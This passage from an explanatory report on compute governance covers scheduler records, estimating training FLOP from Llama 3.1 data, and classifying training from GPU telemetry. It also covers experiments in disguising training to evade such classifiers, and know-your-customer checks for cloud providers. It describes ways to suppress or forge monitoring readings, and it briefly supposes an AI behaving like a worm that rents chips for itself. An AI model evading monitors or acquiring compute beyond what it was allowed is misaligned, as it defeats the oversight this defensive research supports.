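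A rival version of Slurm would also struggle to keep up with NVIDIA's. Danish Faruqui, who heads the advisory firm Fab Economics, told InfoWorld that many of the leading Slurm developers now work for NVIDIA. This would be much less of a problem for someone who only wanted to avoid reporting, because they could take each new version from NVIDIA and remove only the reporting feature.

Support for new hardware gives operators another reason to use NVIDIA's own version. Rawat said that Slurm had already gained support for NVIDIA's programming tools faster than for AMD's and Intel's equivalents. Kerner reports that NVIDIA's new Kubernetes tools will get access to its latest GPUs. But NVIDIA has given the driver that Kubernetes uses to allocate its GPUs to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, the vendor-neutral body that hosts Kubernetes, so outsiders now have a say in that driver.

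Large customers also have influence, because SchedMD designs its major projects with the most important of them. According to Warren, US energy and defense procurement documents often require Slurm. The government could use those contracts to ask for better records, at least on the machines it pays for.

### Where else the same facts appear

A large training run leaves traces in several places besides the scheduler, and the table compares the scheduler with five of them. A hypervisor is software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, and firmware is low-level software built into a chip or device.

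| Source | What it can show | Who can silence it on a rented cluster | Who can silence it on an owned cluster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scheduler | Which job had which chips, and for how long | The tenant, if it installed the scheduler; otherwise the provider | The owner |
| Billing | Who rented how many machines, and when | The provider | The owner, but the chip seller has its own invoices |
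| Hypervisor | Which tenant's virtual machines ran on which hardware | The provider | The owner |
| Chip firmware | How busy each chip was | Whoever administers the machine can block the readings | The owner can block the readings |
| Network | How much data the machines exchanged | The provider | The owner |
| Power meter | How much electricity the site used | The provider, except for the electricity supplier's meter | The owner, except for the electricity supplier's meter |

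A tenant on a rented cluster can replace the scheduler and still leave the provider with good evidence about its jobs. For example, Anthropic's scheduler, Cartographer, assigns machines to training jobs on AWS, but it has to pass those assignments through the Kubernetes API server, which AWS runs. DasSarma also said that Anthropic's largest training job sits in a single namespace (a named division of a Kubernetes cluster), sometimes as a single Kubernetes object. If AWS logged the requests to that server, it could see the size of the job without relying on Cartographer.

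A tenant that rents whole machines leaves their owner with less control. There may be no hypervisor, and the tenant's own staff may maintain the firmware. OpenAI's job advertisement for its training clusters, for instance, includes setting up bare machines and upgrading their firmware. NVIDIA's data center GPUs load only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, so the tenant can't rewrite that firmware as it could rewrite Slurm. But the tenant can delay an update that adds reporting, and it can stop the chip's readings from leaving the machine.

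When a developer owns its cluster, the electricity supplier's meter is one of the few records the developer doesn't control. The 16,000 GPUs that Meta used for Llama 3 were rated at 700 watts each, or about 11 megawatts in total, which the supplier would almost certainly notice. But the meter reading would be much the same if the GPUs were running sixteen unrelated 1,000-GPU jobs, and a site with its own gas turbines could keep much of its consumption off the meter.

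## Estimating training compute from job records

A job record gives GPU-hours, but the legal thresholds are in FLOP. To convert GPU-hours to FLOP, a cloud provider needs to know the chips' top speed and what share of it the job achieved. The provider can look up the top speed but usually has to guess the share, and a reasonable guess can be off by a factor of two or more. The developer can make a better estimate from the model's size and the amount of training data, which the provider usually doesn't know.

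### Two formulas

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) help developers work out whether the EU's rules apply to them. In an annex, the European Commission describes two ways to estimate training compute. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

- C is the training compute, in FLOP.
- N is the number of chips.
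- L is how long they ran, in seconds.
- H is the peak speed of one chip, in FLOP per second.
- U is utilisation, the average share of that peak speed that the chips achieved.

A provider can take N and L from the scheduler and H from the chip's data sheet. If the number of chips changed during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds up the results. This method suits scheduler records because they have a separate entry for each job.

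The other formula starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, or weights. D is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model processes during training, including repeats. The 6 is approximately the number of operations per parameter for each token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. Working out how to adjust each parameter takes about four more.

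Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, a design known as mixture of experts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, says that P should include only the active parameters for these models. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion for each token, an estimate based on its full size would overstate its compute by a factor of 20.

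### A worked example: Llama 3.1

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from July 2024, for outsiders to try both formulas. Meta reports that training took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100 chips. According to NVIDIA, an H100's peak speed is 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in BF16, the 16-bit number format that Meta used. If the chips had run at that speed the whole time, they would have performed:

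30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This matches the figure in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The upper bound from the GPU-hours is above 10^26, the threshold in the American state laws, but the model's training compute was only about 38% of that threshold. A provider that reported every customer whose upper bound passed 10^26 would therefore have reported Meta for a model below the threshold.

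Dividing the second result by the first gives a utilisation of 35%. Meta measured utilisation between 38% and 43%, and failures and maintenance took up to a tenth of the time. A utilisation of 41% for 90% of the time would give about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues got almost the same result, 4.06 × 10^25, from a more detailed calculation that accounts for the length of the training texts. The close match may be partly luck, since Meta's GPU-hours could also include fine-tuning.

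The results are less tidy for the two smaller models in the family. The table assumes Meta trained each on 15 trillion tokens, which is roughly the figure Meta gives.

| Model | H100-hours | Upper bound from GPU-hours | 6 × P × D | Implied utilisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 million | 5.2 × 10^24 | 7.2 × 10^23 | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.0 million | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 25% |
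| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | 1.1 × 10^26 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 35% |

Either the smaller models used their chips less efficiently, or their GPU-hours include a lot of work besides the main training run. A provider that assumed 40% utilisation for all three models would get the largest about right but overestimate the smallest almost threefold. It would put the 70B model almost exactly at the EU threshold of 10^25, although the developer's formula gives a figure well below it. The provider wouldn't need to assume a utilisation rate for the 8B model, because even the upper bound is below 10^25.

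### How much the utilisation guess matters

Erben and colleagues report that language model training typically achieves between 20% and 60% of peak speed. Chips lose time while they fetch data from memory, and some calculations can't start until others finish. Larger clusters can also be less efficient. Meta's utilisation fell from 43% on 8,192 GPUs to 41% on 16,384, and to 38% when it trained on very long texts.

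This range is narrow enough for a provider to tell, in many cases, whether a developer crossed the 10^26 FLOP threshold. Training with 10^26 FLOP takes 28 million H100-hours at peak speed, 47 million at 60% utilisation and 140 million at 20%. A developer that used less than 28 million H100-hours for 16-bit training can't have crossed the threshold, and one that used 200 million on a single model almost certainly did. If a developer used 100 million, the provider can't tell whether it crossed the threshold.

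The Commission accepts any method of estimation, as long as the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. GPU-hours alone don't meet that standard. A provider that assumes 40% utilization could be off by half in either direction, even if the true figure is in the usual range. The Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples. That would give 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, about 45% more than Meta reported.

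The developer can calculate utilisation from its training log, which records how long each training step took and how much text the model processed in that time. A provider has to ask the developer for those numbers. It may be able to see how busy the chips were, but this usually measures only the share of time a chip was running anything at all, so a chip that spends most of its time waiting for data from memory can still appear 100% busy.

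The H100 also has built-in counters that track floating-point operations. These could help a provider avoid guessing when its customer cooperates, but they are weak evidence against a customer who doesn't. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that NVIDIA designed the counters for debugging and that people can access them through the chip's firmware.

Even a rough estimate can reveal that a developer has greatly understated its training compute. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them. Suppose a developer had used 30.84 million H100-hours and claimed a total of 8 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. That would imply a utilisation of 7%, and a regulator could reasonably ask why the developer had used such expensive hardware so inefficiently. But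 the same calculation gives only 14% for Llama 3.1 8B, so a regulator should treat a low figure as a reason to ask questions rather than as sufficient grounds for a fine.

Erben and colleagues want developers to report the results of both formulas so that regulators can investigate large differences. In a comparison of 23 models, the two results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

### Number formats, failures and repeated work

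The upper bound is only valid if the provider knows which number format the job used. An H100 can perform 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit speed. The Commission counts operations equally whatever their precision, so the same GPU-hours could represent twice as much compute. Scheduler records don't include the format, so a cautious provider would need to assume 8-bit training. It could then rule out a 10^26-operation run only if the job used fewer than 14 million H100-hours.

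Failures have a limited effect on these estimates. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, more than eight a day, yet the chips were doing useful training over 90% of the time. Each restart repeats any work done since the developer last saved the model. The Commission's guidelines don't list this repeated work among the kinds of compute that developers may leave out.

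The list does include another form of repetition, in which developers sometimes discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them when needed. This can add about two operations per parameter for each token to the formula's six, an increase of a third. A perfectly accurate counter on the chip would then give a higher total than the Commission asks for. Meta arranged most of its training to avoid needing this technique.

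### Which jobs count

The EU's AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, and the Commission interprets this as all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

| Work | Must the developer count it? |
| --- | --- |
| Pre-training, the main run on a very large body of text | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes, because they update the model's parameters |
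| Generating synthetic training data that isn't publicly accessible | Yes, including samples the developer discards |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training other models whose parameters the developer merges into this one | Yes |
| Experiments that only teach the staff something | No |
| Testing the finished model | No |
| Training a "parent" model that this one learns from (distillation) | No |
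| Training a reward model, which scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |

A provider can't apply these rules from scheduler records. An experiment and a real training run can use the same program on the same number of chips, and even the developer may not know at the time which one a job will turn out to be. While fine-tuning Llama 3, Meta trained several versions with different data and settings, then averaged their parameters. Any version included in the average counts toward the total, but a version that Meta rejected would count as an experiment.

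Synthetic data raises similar problems. For some of its fine-tuning data, Meta had a model write 10 to 30 answers to each question and kept only the best. The Commission's rule counts the compute used to generate all the answers, including the discarded ones. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data, but a developer might publish its synthetic data to avoid counting the compute.

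Erben and colleagues would not count the compute used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse, whether or not the data is private, because they consider such data closer to an ordinary dataset than to part of the training. They acknowledge that the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. They also advise against exempting particular techniques, since hardware measurements show the total compute but not which technique used it. The Commission's guidelines contain half a dozen exemptions, so a developer that wants to use them has to keep records of what each job was for.

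Erben and colleagues' most useful suggestion for anyone working from job records is that developers wouldn't have to track minor techniques in detail if these together used less than 20% of the total compute, unless a regulator asked. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would probably reduce the task to finding the pre-training jobs, since they estimate that fine-tuning on example answers took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training.

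The same job can also count toward several models. If a developer makes a chatbot and a coding model from one pre-trained model, the pre-training compute counts in full toward both. The totals for the developer's models could then add up to more compute than its cluster performed, so a regulator can't check them just by comparing their sum with the cluster's GPU-hours.

Different rules apply when a company fine-tunes somebody else's model. The test is whether the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the draft and final guidelines by the law firm Orrick. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, or roughly 9 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. To work out that limit, a cloud provider would need to know which model its customer had started from.

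### Reinforcement learning and inference

Reinforcement learning makes both formulas less accurate. In a typical setup, the model writes several attempts at a problem, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. Writing an attempt takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training on it takes six. If the model writes 16 attempts of equal length and trains on only one, the total is 38 operations per parameter for each token of that attempt. A developer that put only the training tokens into the 6 × P × D formula would report less than a sixth of the compute it used.

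Generating training data can take far more compute than training on it. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that taught itself the board game Go, searched through many possible continuations before each move. Erben and colleagues estimate that choosing a move took 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took 10^11, so more than 99% of the compute went into generating the data. They would count all of it as training compute, because the games the program learned from depended on its current skill.

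GPU-hours include the time a model spends generating attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning, but a provider would probably overestimate the compute used. Language models generate one token at a time, and the chips spend much of that time fetching parameters from memory, so utilisation is usually far lower than in pre-training. If a provider assumed its usual 40% utilisation for these jobs, its estimate could be several times too high. GPU-hours become less reliable for estimating FLOP as reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training.

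It also weakens the link between FLOP and what a model can do. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, spent about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on the stages after pre-training. Those stages greatly improved the model's reasoning. Erben and colleagues also describe a small model whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% as much compute as its original training. Additions of 2% or 20% are small when thresholds are a factor of ten apart.

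Distillation has a similar effect, because a smaller model can gain abilities from a larger one without the larger model's training compute counting toward its total. Meta used Llama 3.1 405B to improve the smaller models in the family, but under the Commission's guidelines, the 70B model's total wouldn't include the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the 405B model.

Models can also perform better by using more compute after training. Many now reason at length before they answer, and they often do better on hard problems when they write more. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so an answer ten times longer needs roughly ten times the compute. This compute does not count toward a training threshold, so two models with the same training total could differ a great deal in ability, depending on how much compute their users are willing to pay for.

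Erben and colleagues still considered training compute the best measure available before a model's release. They warned that this measure would stop working if developers kept reusing the same pre-trained models and improved them through additional training that used little compute, though they saw no sign of this in 2025. They considered compute that customers use after release outside the scope of a threshold for developers.

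A regulator could also ask for GPU-hours spent on inference, since schedulers and orchestrators can record those. But the total would depend mostly on how many customers a model had. A popular chatbot that gives short answers could use more GPU-hours than a much more capable model that a few researchers run for days on a single problem.

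## Telling training from other work

The 221,184 GPU-hours in the earlier Slurm example could have been spent training a language model, answering questions with a finished one, or simulating the weather. A regulator with a training threshold has to tell these apart. Researchers use the term "workload classification" for inferring from records and telemetry (measurements that machines report about themselves) whether a job is training, inference or something else.

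Even companies that build models use most of their research compute for something other than the final training of models they release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final training runs of released models accounted for 9.6% of this spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over similar periods. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These are rough estimates of money, not FLOP, but a regulator who attributed all of OpenAI's research compute to the final training of its released models could have overestimated the compute used for that training by a factor of about ten.

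### What a cloud provider can see

Heim and colleagues sort the data a provider might use into five levels, based on privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers in late 2023 and early 2024.

| Level | Examples | Do providers already hold it? | Can the customer distort it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer information | Name, billing address, IP addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
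| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours used | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster telemetry | Power draw, traffic between nodes | Yes | Only by changing the job, which probably slows it |
| Node telemetry | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some do | Only by changing the job, which probably slows it |
| Code and data | The program, its settings, the training text | No | Providers usually can't inspect it |

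Billing records already help distinguish training from other work. In 2024, Heim and colleagues thought that a customer renting tens of thousands of AI chips on a fast network was much more likely than other customers to be training a large model. Such records are weaker evidence when a company trains and serves its models on the same cluster.

Telemetry adds some detail, because large training runs are expected to keep their chips steadily busy, send data between chips in regular patterns and exchange little with the outside internet. A provider could record examples of known jobs on each type of cluster it rents out, ask large customers to declare what they are running, and compare the declarations with the telemetry. If the two didn't match, it would investigate. The classifier's task is fairly modest, because it only has to check the customer's claim.

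### Why training looks different

A chip training a model repeats a cycle of three steps. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions. In the backward pass, the chip works out how each weight should change. The optimizer update then changes the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass.

In the earlier formula, the backward pass takes four of the six operations per parameter and the forward pass takes two, so training takes about three times as much arithmetic as inference on the same text. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, argue that this physically limits how well a developer can disguise training. The developer can spread the extra energy use over time or reduce it by training less, but can't eliminate it while still updating the weights.

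This is true of the energy for each token, but a monitor measures energy per second and usually has no count of the tokens the chip processed. A chip running inference on three times as much text as a training chip could use about as much energy. Rahman and Tajdari also provide evidence against any simple cut-off. Of the 286 non-training configurations they examined on one type of H100, 101 (35%) had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range typical of training.

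A classifier therefore has to look at how the readings change over time. The extra arithmetic matters mainly because a developer who wants to disguise training by making a chip's power use resemble light inference has to train more slowly.

The optimizer update may be an even better sign of training than the backward pass. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found that the update did the most to make training stand out in a GPU's power draw. During the update, the chip probably spends most of its time moving data to and from memory, so its power draw dips briefly.

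### A trial on nine types of GPU

Earlier work by Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) sorted AI training jobs by neural network design, rather than separating training from other work. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* released readings from seven sensors on each GPU for 3,430 labelled training jobs on a university cluster. The challenge was to identify which of 26 designs each job used. Their best accuracy was 93% with a minute of data from the middle of a job and 83% with the first minute, perhaps because many jobs start by loading data in much the same way.

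Later classifiers reached 95% accuracy on this dataset. Ansari cites that figure as the accuracy of identifying AI training, but every labelled job in the dataset is training, so the figure can't measure how well the classifiers distinguish training from other work. The result does show that telemetry can reveal what kind of model a customer is training, which matters for the privacy objections covered later.

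Rahman and Tajdari tried to detect whether a GPU is training a model at all, which is the question that matters for a threshold. They used nine readings that NVIDIA's management software provides on the company's recent GPUs. The readings cover how busy the chip and its memory are, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and data traffic in each direction between the GPU and the rest of the computer. Taking each reading once a second didn't measurably slow the job.

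They collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a data center chip. Of these, 867 were training, including 421 that they had disguised. Another 352 were inference, such as chatbots and speech recognition, and 185 were other work, such as scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The runs took about 117 GPU-hours in total, less than the example job uses in seven minutes.

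The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, in this case 400. It received readings in 30-second windows, each summarised as 166 numbers, such as the average power draw and how regularly the draw rose and fell. It correctly labelled 98.2% of the windows as training or not. It missed 1.1% of the training windows and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the others as training.

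The test runs were new to the classifier, but many repeated workloads it had already seen. In a harder test on undisguised work, Rahman and Tajdari left one workload at a time out of the classifier's training data, and accuracy on the missing workload averaged 97.6%. When they instead left out one GPU model at a time, accuracy on undisguised work was at least 99.4%, so a provider might not have to build a new classifier whenever NVIDIA releases a new chip.

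### Disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds in which they invented ways to disguise training, measured how many got past the classifier, and retrained it on what they had learned. They ended up with 20 families of disguise. To estimate how the classifier would do against a new kind, they trained it on all but one family and tested it on the one they had left out.

| Round | Kind of disguise | Detection before any retraining | Detection of an unfamiliar disguise after retraining |
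| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Manipulating how busy the chip appears | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Reducing memory use or imitating non-AI work | 0–91% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Making training look like inference | 52–60% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combined disguises on one GPU | 19–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Disguises across several GPUs | 72–100% | At least 99.6% |
| 5 | Designed with knowledge of the classifier | Not tested | 43–87% |

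A provider that trained its classifier only on honest customers would miss many disguises, and in one case all of them. After retraining on examples of a particular disguise, the classifier detected that disguise every time, and it averaged 92% against disguises it had not seen.

The multi-GPU result matters most for large training runs. Rahman and Tajdari think the classifier learned to recognise the constant data exchange between chips training a model together. None of its nine readings measures NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs that carries much of this traffic, so the classifier must have picked up the pattern indirectly, from its effects on power draw and the other readings. A provider that could measure NVLink traffic might do better still.

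The fifth round produced the worst results. Rahman and Tajdari describe it as a disaster scenario in which a developer has stolen the regulator's classifier. A developer might not need to steal it, because Rahman and Tajdari have released their classifier, and any customer could study it if a provider adopted it unchanged. The disguises that were hardest to detect in this round were caught 43% of the time. They applied to a light form of fine-tuning that changes only a small part of a model, so they would be less useful to a developer training a large model from scratch.

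Disguising training also slows it down. In a separate set of tests, Gargiulo and Kulp measured slowdowns of 28% to 69% for four kinds of disguise. With slowdowns that large, a developer would need 1.4 to 3.3 times as many GPU-hours for the same result. For a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B, that would mean 43 million to 100 million H100-hours instead of 31 million. The developer would have to pay for the extra hours, which would appear in the provider's billing records. These tests used small models on a single GPU, so the slowdown on a large cluster could be quite different.

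### From eight GPUs to a real data center

Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs at once, all in one machine, whereas Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,000. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger runs to be at least as recognisable, because the chips exchange even more data. This is plausible, but the networks between machines in a large cluster differ from the links inside a single machine, and nobody in this trial tried to disguise a job on a large cluster.

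A more serious gap is that they didn't test inference services with many simultaneous users, which is how companies run popular chatbots. Such services probably account for much of the innocent work a provider would need to recognise, and the 3% false-positive rate might be higher or lower for them. They also tested only NVIDIA chips, so the results don't cover Google's or Amazon's own AI chips.

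All these results depend on genuine readings. A tenant that controls only its own programs can't alter what the provider's monitoring software reads. But whoever controls the whole machine can reset, forge or suppress a GPU's counters, as Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*. A later section covers ways to make the readings trustworthy.

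Monfared and colleagues tried a method that does not use the counters. They sent puzzles to the GPU and timed the answers, since a chip that is busy with something else takes longer to respond. This can help show that a chip is in use, but not that it is training a model. The puzzles also take up computing time and electricity.

Gargiulo and Kulp instead measured a GPU's power from outside. They clamped a coil around an H200's power cables to pick up changes in the current, and recorded ten million readings a second for five seconds at a time. They made 930 recordings of ordinary work, covering 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for models it hadn't seen before.

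They also made 680 recordings of disguised training. Against disguises it hadn't seen, the classifier detected three of the four kinds at least 99% of the time. It detected the fourth, which was again a light form of fine-tuning, between 48% and 88% of the time. Adding a rule that checks for the power dip during the optimizer update raised that detection rate to at least 98%. But they designed the rule with this disguise in mind, so the figure is weak evidence of how well it would work on a new one.

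The operator can't forge these readings in software, but somebody has to install the coil and protect it from tampering. The study also used a single chip, and Gargiulo and Kulp arranged the training so that every recording contained at least one complete optimizer update. A run with longer training steps would need longer recordings.

A cheaper outside check is to measure the whole computer's power. Rahman and Tajdari did this with a smart plug on one desktop machine. Some disguises made the CPU work hard, which raised the power used outside the GPU to 180–230 watts, compared with about 70–80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work. The GPU's own readings didn't include this extra power.

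These results are more encouraging than many people expected. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought that classifying chip activity from measurements such as power would probably be difficult. But they were considering a government that fully controlled its own data centers and was trying to cheat on a treaty. The 2026 trials are a better guide to what a cloud provider could learn about its customers.

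### How many innocent jobs would a provider flag?

When hidden training is rare, even a 3% false positive rate can mean that most flagged jobs are not training. Suppose customers tell a provider that 10,000 of their jobs this month are not training, and 20 of those statements are false. If the classifier's error rates for 30-second windows also applied to whole jobs, it would catch all or nearly all of the 20 training jobs, but it would also flag 3.06% of the other 9,980, or about 305. Only about 6% of the 325 flagged jobs would be training.

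In the trial, more than 97% of the windows that the classifier labelled as training were training. That share is lower in this example because training makes up only 0.2% of the jobs, compared with 62% of the trial's runs. If the 20 customers used a disguise that the classifier caught only 43% of the time, it would flag about 314 jobs, nine of them training.

Heim and colleagues warned in 2024 that even a 5% error rate might be too high if providers had to report every flagged customer to a regulator. The scheduler can help because it records the size of each job. If only 200 of the 10,000 jobs used enough GPU-hours to matter for a threshold, the classifier would wrongly flag about six of them, and the provider could call those customers before reporting anyone.

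The error rate for whole jobs could be very different from 3%. An hour contains 120 separate windows of 30 seconds. If errors fell at random and one suspicious window was enough to flag a job, the provider would flag about 98% of innocent jobs within an hour. If it instead flagged a job only when at least a fifth of its windows looked like training, it would flag almost no innocent jobs after a few hours, and it would still catch a disguised job that looked like training in 43% of its windows.

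But the errors probably aren't random. Some customers' inference services might look like training all day, and the provider would keep wrongly flagging those customers however long it watched. In the last round of their trial, Rahman and Tajdari added more examples of ordinary language model inference on data center chips, which suggests that the classifier had trouble with this kind of work. To learn the classifier's real error rate, a provider would need to test it on complete jobs from its own customers.

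The classifier gives a probability of training rather than a yes or no, so its users could choose how high that probability must be before they investigate. An inspector looking for secret training might investigate anything above 30%, while a cloud company that didn't want to upset its customers might wait for 95%.

### When training includes inference

Reinforcement learning causes a problem that a more accurate classifier wouldn't solve. It includes a stage, called a rollout, in which the model writes its attempts at a task. This stage is inference, but the developer does it to train the model.

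Rollouts take up much of each training step in reinforcement learning. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, measured their share of the step time at 49% in one test and 58% in another with longer answers. They cite earlier measurements of about 70%, 85% and more than 90%. In the tests in *RollPacker* (2025), the weight-update stage took only 21–23% of the time.

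A classifier that looks for backward passes and optimizer updates would label most of this work as inference. The label would accurately describe what the chips were doing, but a regulator who relied on it could leave out compute that counts toward the model's total. In the previous section's example, where a model wrote 16 attempts and trained on one, writing the attempts took 32 of the 38 operations.

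Neither Rahman and Tajdari nor Gargiulo and Kulp list reinforcement learning among the kinds of training they tested. Their short windows would also be a problem when the same chips alternate between rollouts and updates. In *ROSE*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured rollouts averaging roughly 7 to 10 minutes for a small model, so more than a dozen 30-second windows could pass without a weight update. The provider would have to look at the whole job and treat it as training if updates kept recurring.

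Even this fails if the rollouts and the updates are in separate jobs. *ROSE*, for example, runs rollouts on the same GPUs that are answering customers' questions. Gao and colleagues, at a Hong Kong university and Alibaba, built it to use GPUs that are often idle while serving customers, not to hide anything. In one test, these GPUs used only 19% of their computing capacity on average. Using the spare capacity made training 1.3 to 3.3 times as fast as methods with a fixed set of GPUs.

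Under this arrangement, one chip can serve customers and help train a new model at the same time without ever performing a backward pass. Other chips, possibly in another data center, update the model. The scheduler's records for the serving cluster might show only a long-running inference service.

Rollouts do leave some traces. Gholipour and colleagues note that a training step can't finish until the slowest attempts are done, so some chips may sit idle while they wait. In *RollPacker*'s tests, utilisation quickly dropped to zero on GPUs that had finished their short answers. The chips doing the rollouts also need new weights after each update, whereas an ordinary chatbot can run for weeks on the same weights. A provider could look for regular deliveries of weights in its network records. But in *ROSE*, more than 95% of the weights stay the same from one update to the next, so the system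 sends only the changes, which makes the deliveries smaller and harder to notice.

This also weakens a method that would avoid classifying jobs by their telemetry. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry questions and answers, but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange during ordinary training. But Gao and colleagues could deliver each set of updated weights within 20 seconds over an ordinary 20-gigabit connection. To prevent rollouts, the limit would have to be well below that speed, and even then a developer willing to wait longer for each delivery might be able to use the chips for reinforcement learning.

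## Know-your-customer rules for cloud compute

The Slurm record in the earlier example lists a user called dkim and an account called "research". If the tenant runs the scheduler, the tenant picked both names. To find out who trained the model, somebody has to match those names to a company or person outside the cluster.

Finding out who controls a workload can be hard even when nobody falsifies anything. Suppose dkim works for a small firm in Singapore owned by a holding company in Shanghai. The firm rents its 1,024 GPUs from a reseller, which buys capacity in bulk from a large cloud provider. The provider's invoices name the reseller, and the reseller's contract names the Singapore firm. Neither mentions the holding company, so a regulator who had both documents wouldn't know who controlled the work. If the holding company owned a second firm that rented from another reseller, the regulator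 would have no reason to add the two firms' GPU-hours together.

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules make a business verify who its customers are and who owns them. Banks have followed such rules for decades, and by 2023 Microsoft had called for something similar in AI. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes a scheme for companies that rent out AI chips. The United States has not adopted it. A US rule that took effect in November 2026 requires some of the same checks, but its purpose is to limit Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries.

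### How Egan and Heim's scheme would work

The scheme would apply only to customers who use very large amounts of compute. Egan and Heim suggested a threshold near the amount used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. Only a handful of models had reached that level. They wanted the government to review the threshold regularly with industry. The government might lower it as better algorithms achieved more with less compute, or raise it as society got better at managing the risks.

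A provider can estimate each customer's total operations from the chip-hours it bills. Because some customers buy more compute as they go instead of stating a total in their contract, the provider would keep a running total and start its checks before a customer reached the threshold. With a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a customer running 1,024 H100s at 40% utilisation would take about 286 days to reach it, which leaves plenty of time for the checks, but a customer running 20,000 would take only about two weeks.

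The running total would include inference as well as training. That would be a serious error if crossing the threshold triggered a fine, but here it only triggers an identity check. For the same reason, it matters less that an estimate based on GPU-hours can be off by a factor of two.

The provider would then ask for the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address and tax number, and the names of its directors and senior managers. It would also identify each "beneficial owner", a person who exercises substantial control over the company or owns at least 25% of it. For these people it would collect full names, dates and places of birth, nationalities, home addresses and the numbers of government identity documents. It would check the answers against government registries. If the customer was reselling the compute, the provider might have to investigate who the end users were.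 In the Singapore example, these checks should let the provider trace the chain from the reseller to dkim's employer and then to Shanghai.

Egan and Heim thought most companies would have this information ready because their banks had already asked for it. They also mentioned a more speculative benefit, which is that a provider that required a legal entity behind every large account could stop an AI system that behaved like a computer worm from renting chips for itself.

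Customers would also describe in general terms what they wanted the compute for. The provider would watch for changes, such as a customer buying far more than the stated project needed, or usage that looked like training when the customer had declared inference. Egan and Heim suggested that providers first check the stated purpose against what they already know from the order, such as the type of cluster, how its GPUs are networked and the number of chip-hours. The classifiers that researchers tested in 2026 would give providers better evidence.

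The provider would keep a record of each decision to supply or refuse compute above the threshold. It would report a customer to the government only if the customer matched a "high-risk" profile. Possible warning signs include:

- a place on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods
- owners, directors or board members with strong ties to a country of concern
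- internet addresses in such a country, or large amounts of data going there
- funding from an unclear source
- a request for much more compute than developers typically use for the most advanced models

A well-known American developer with clear ownership and funding would match few of these warning signs. The government would therefore learn only about large customers who looked suspicious, not about every large training run. But any developer planning the largest training run so far might match the last sign. A government that used that sign alone would receive reports mainly about the industry's leaders, which isn't necessarily bad but has little to do with hidden identities.

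Internet addresses are weak evidence of a customer's location, since a customer can route its connection through another country. Ownership documents are harder to fake, but their reliability depends on the registry behind them.

### What happened when banks did this

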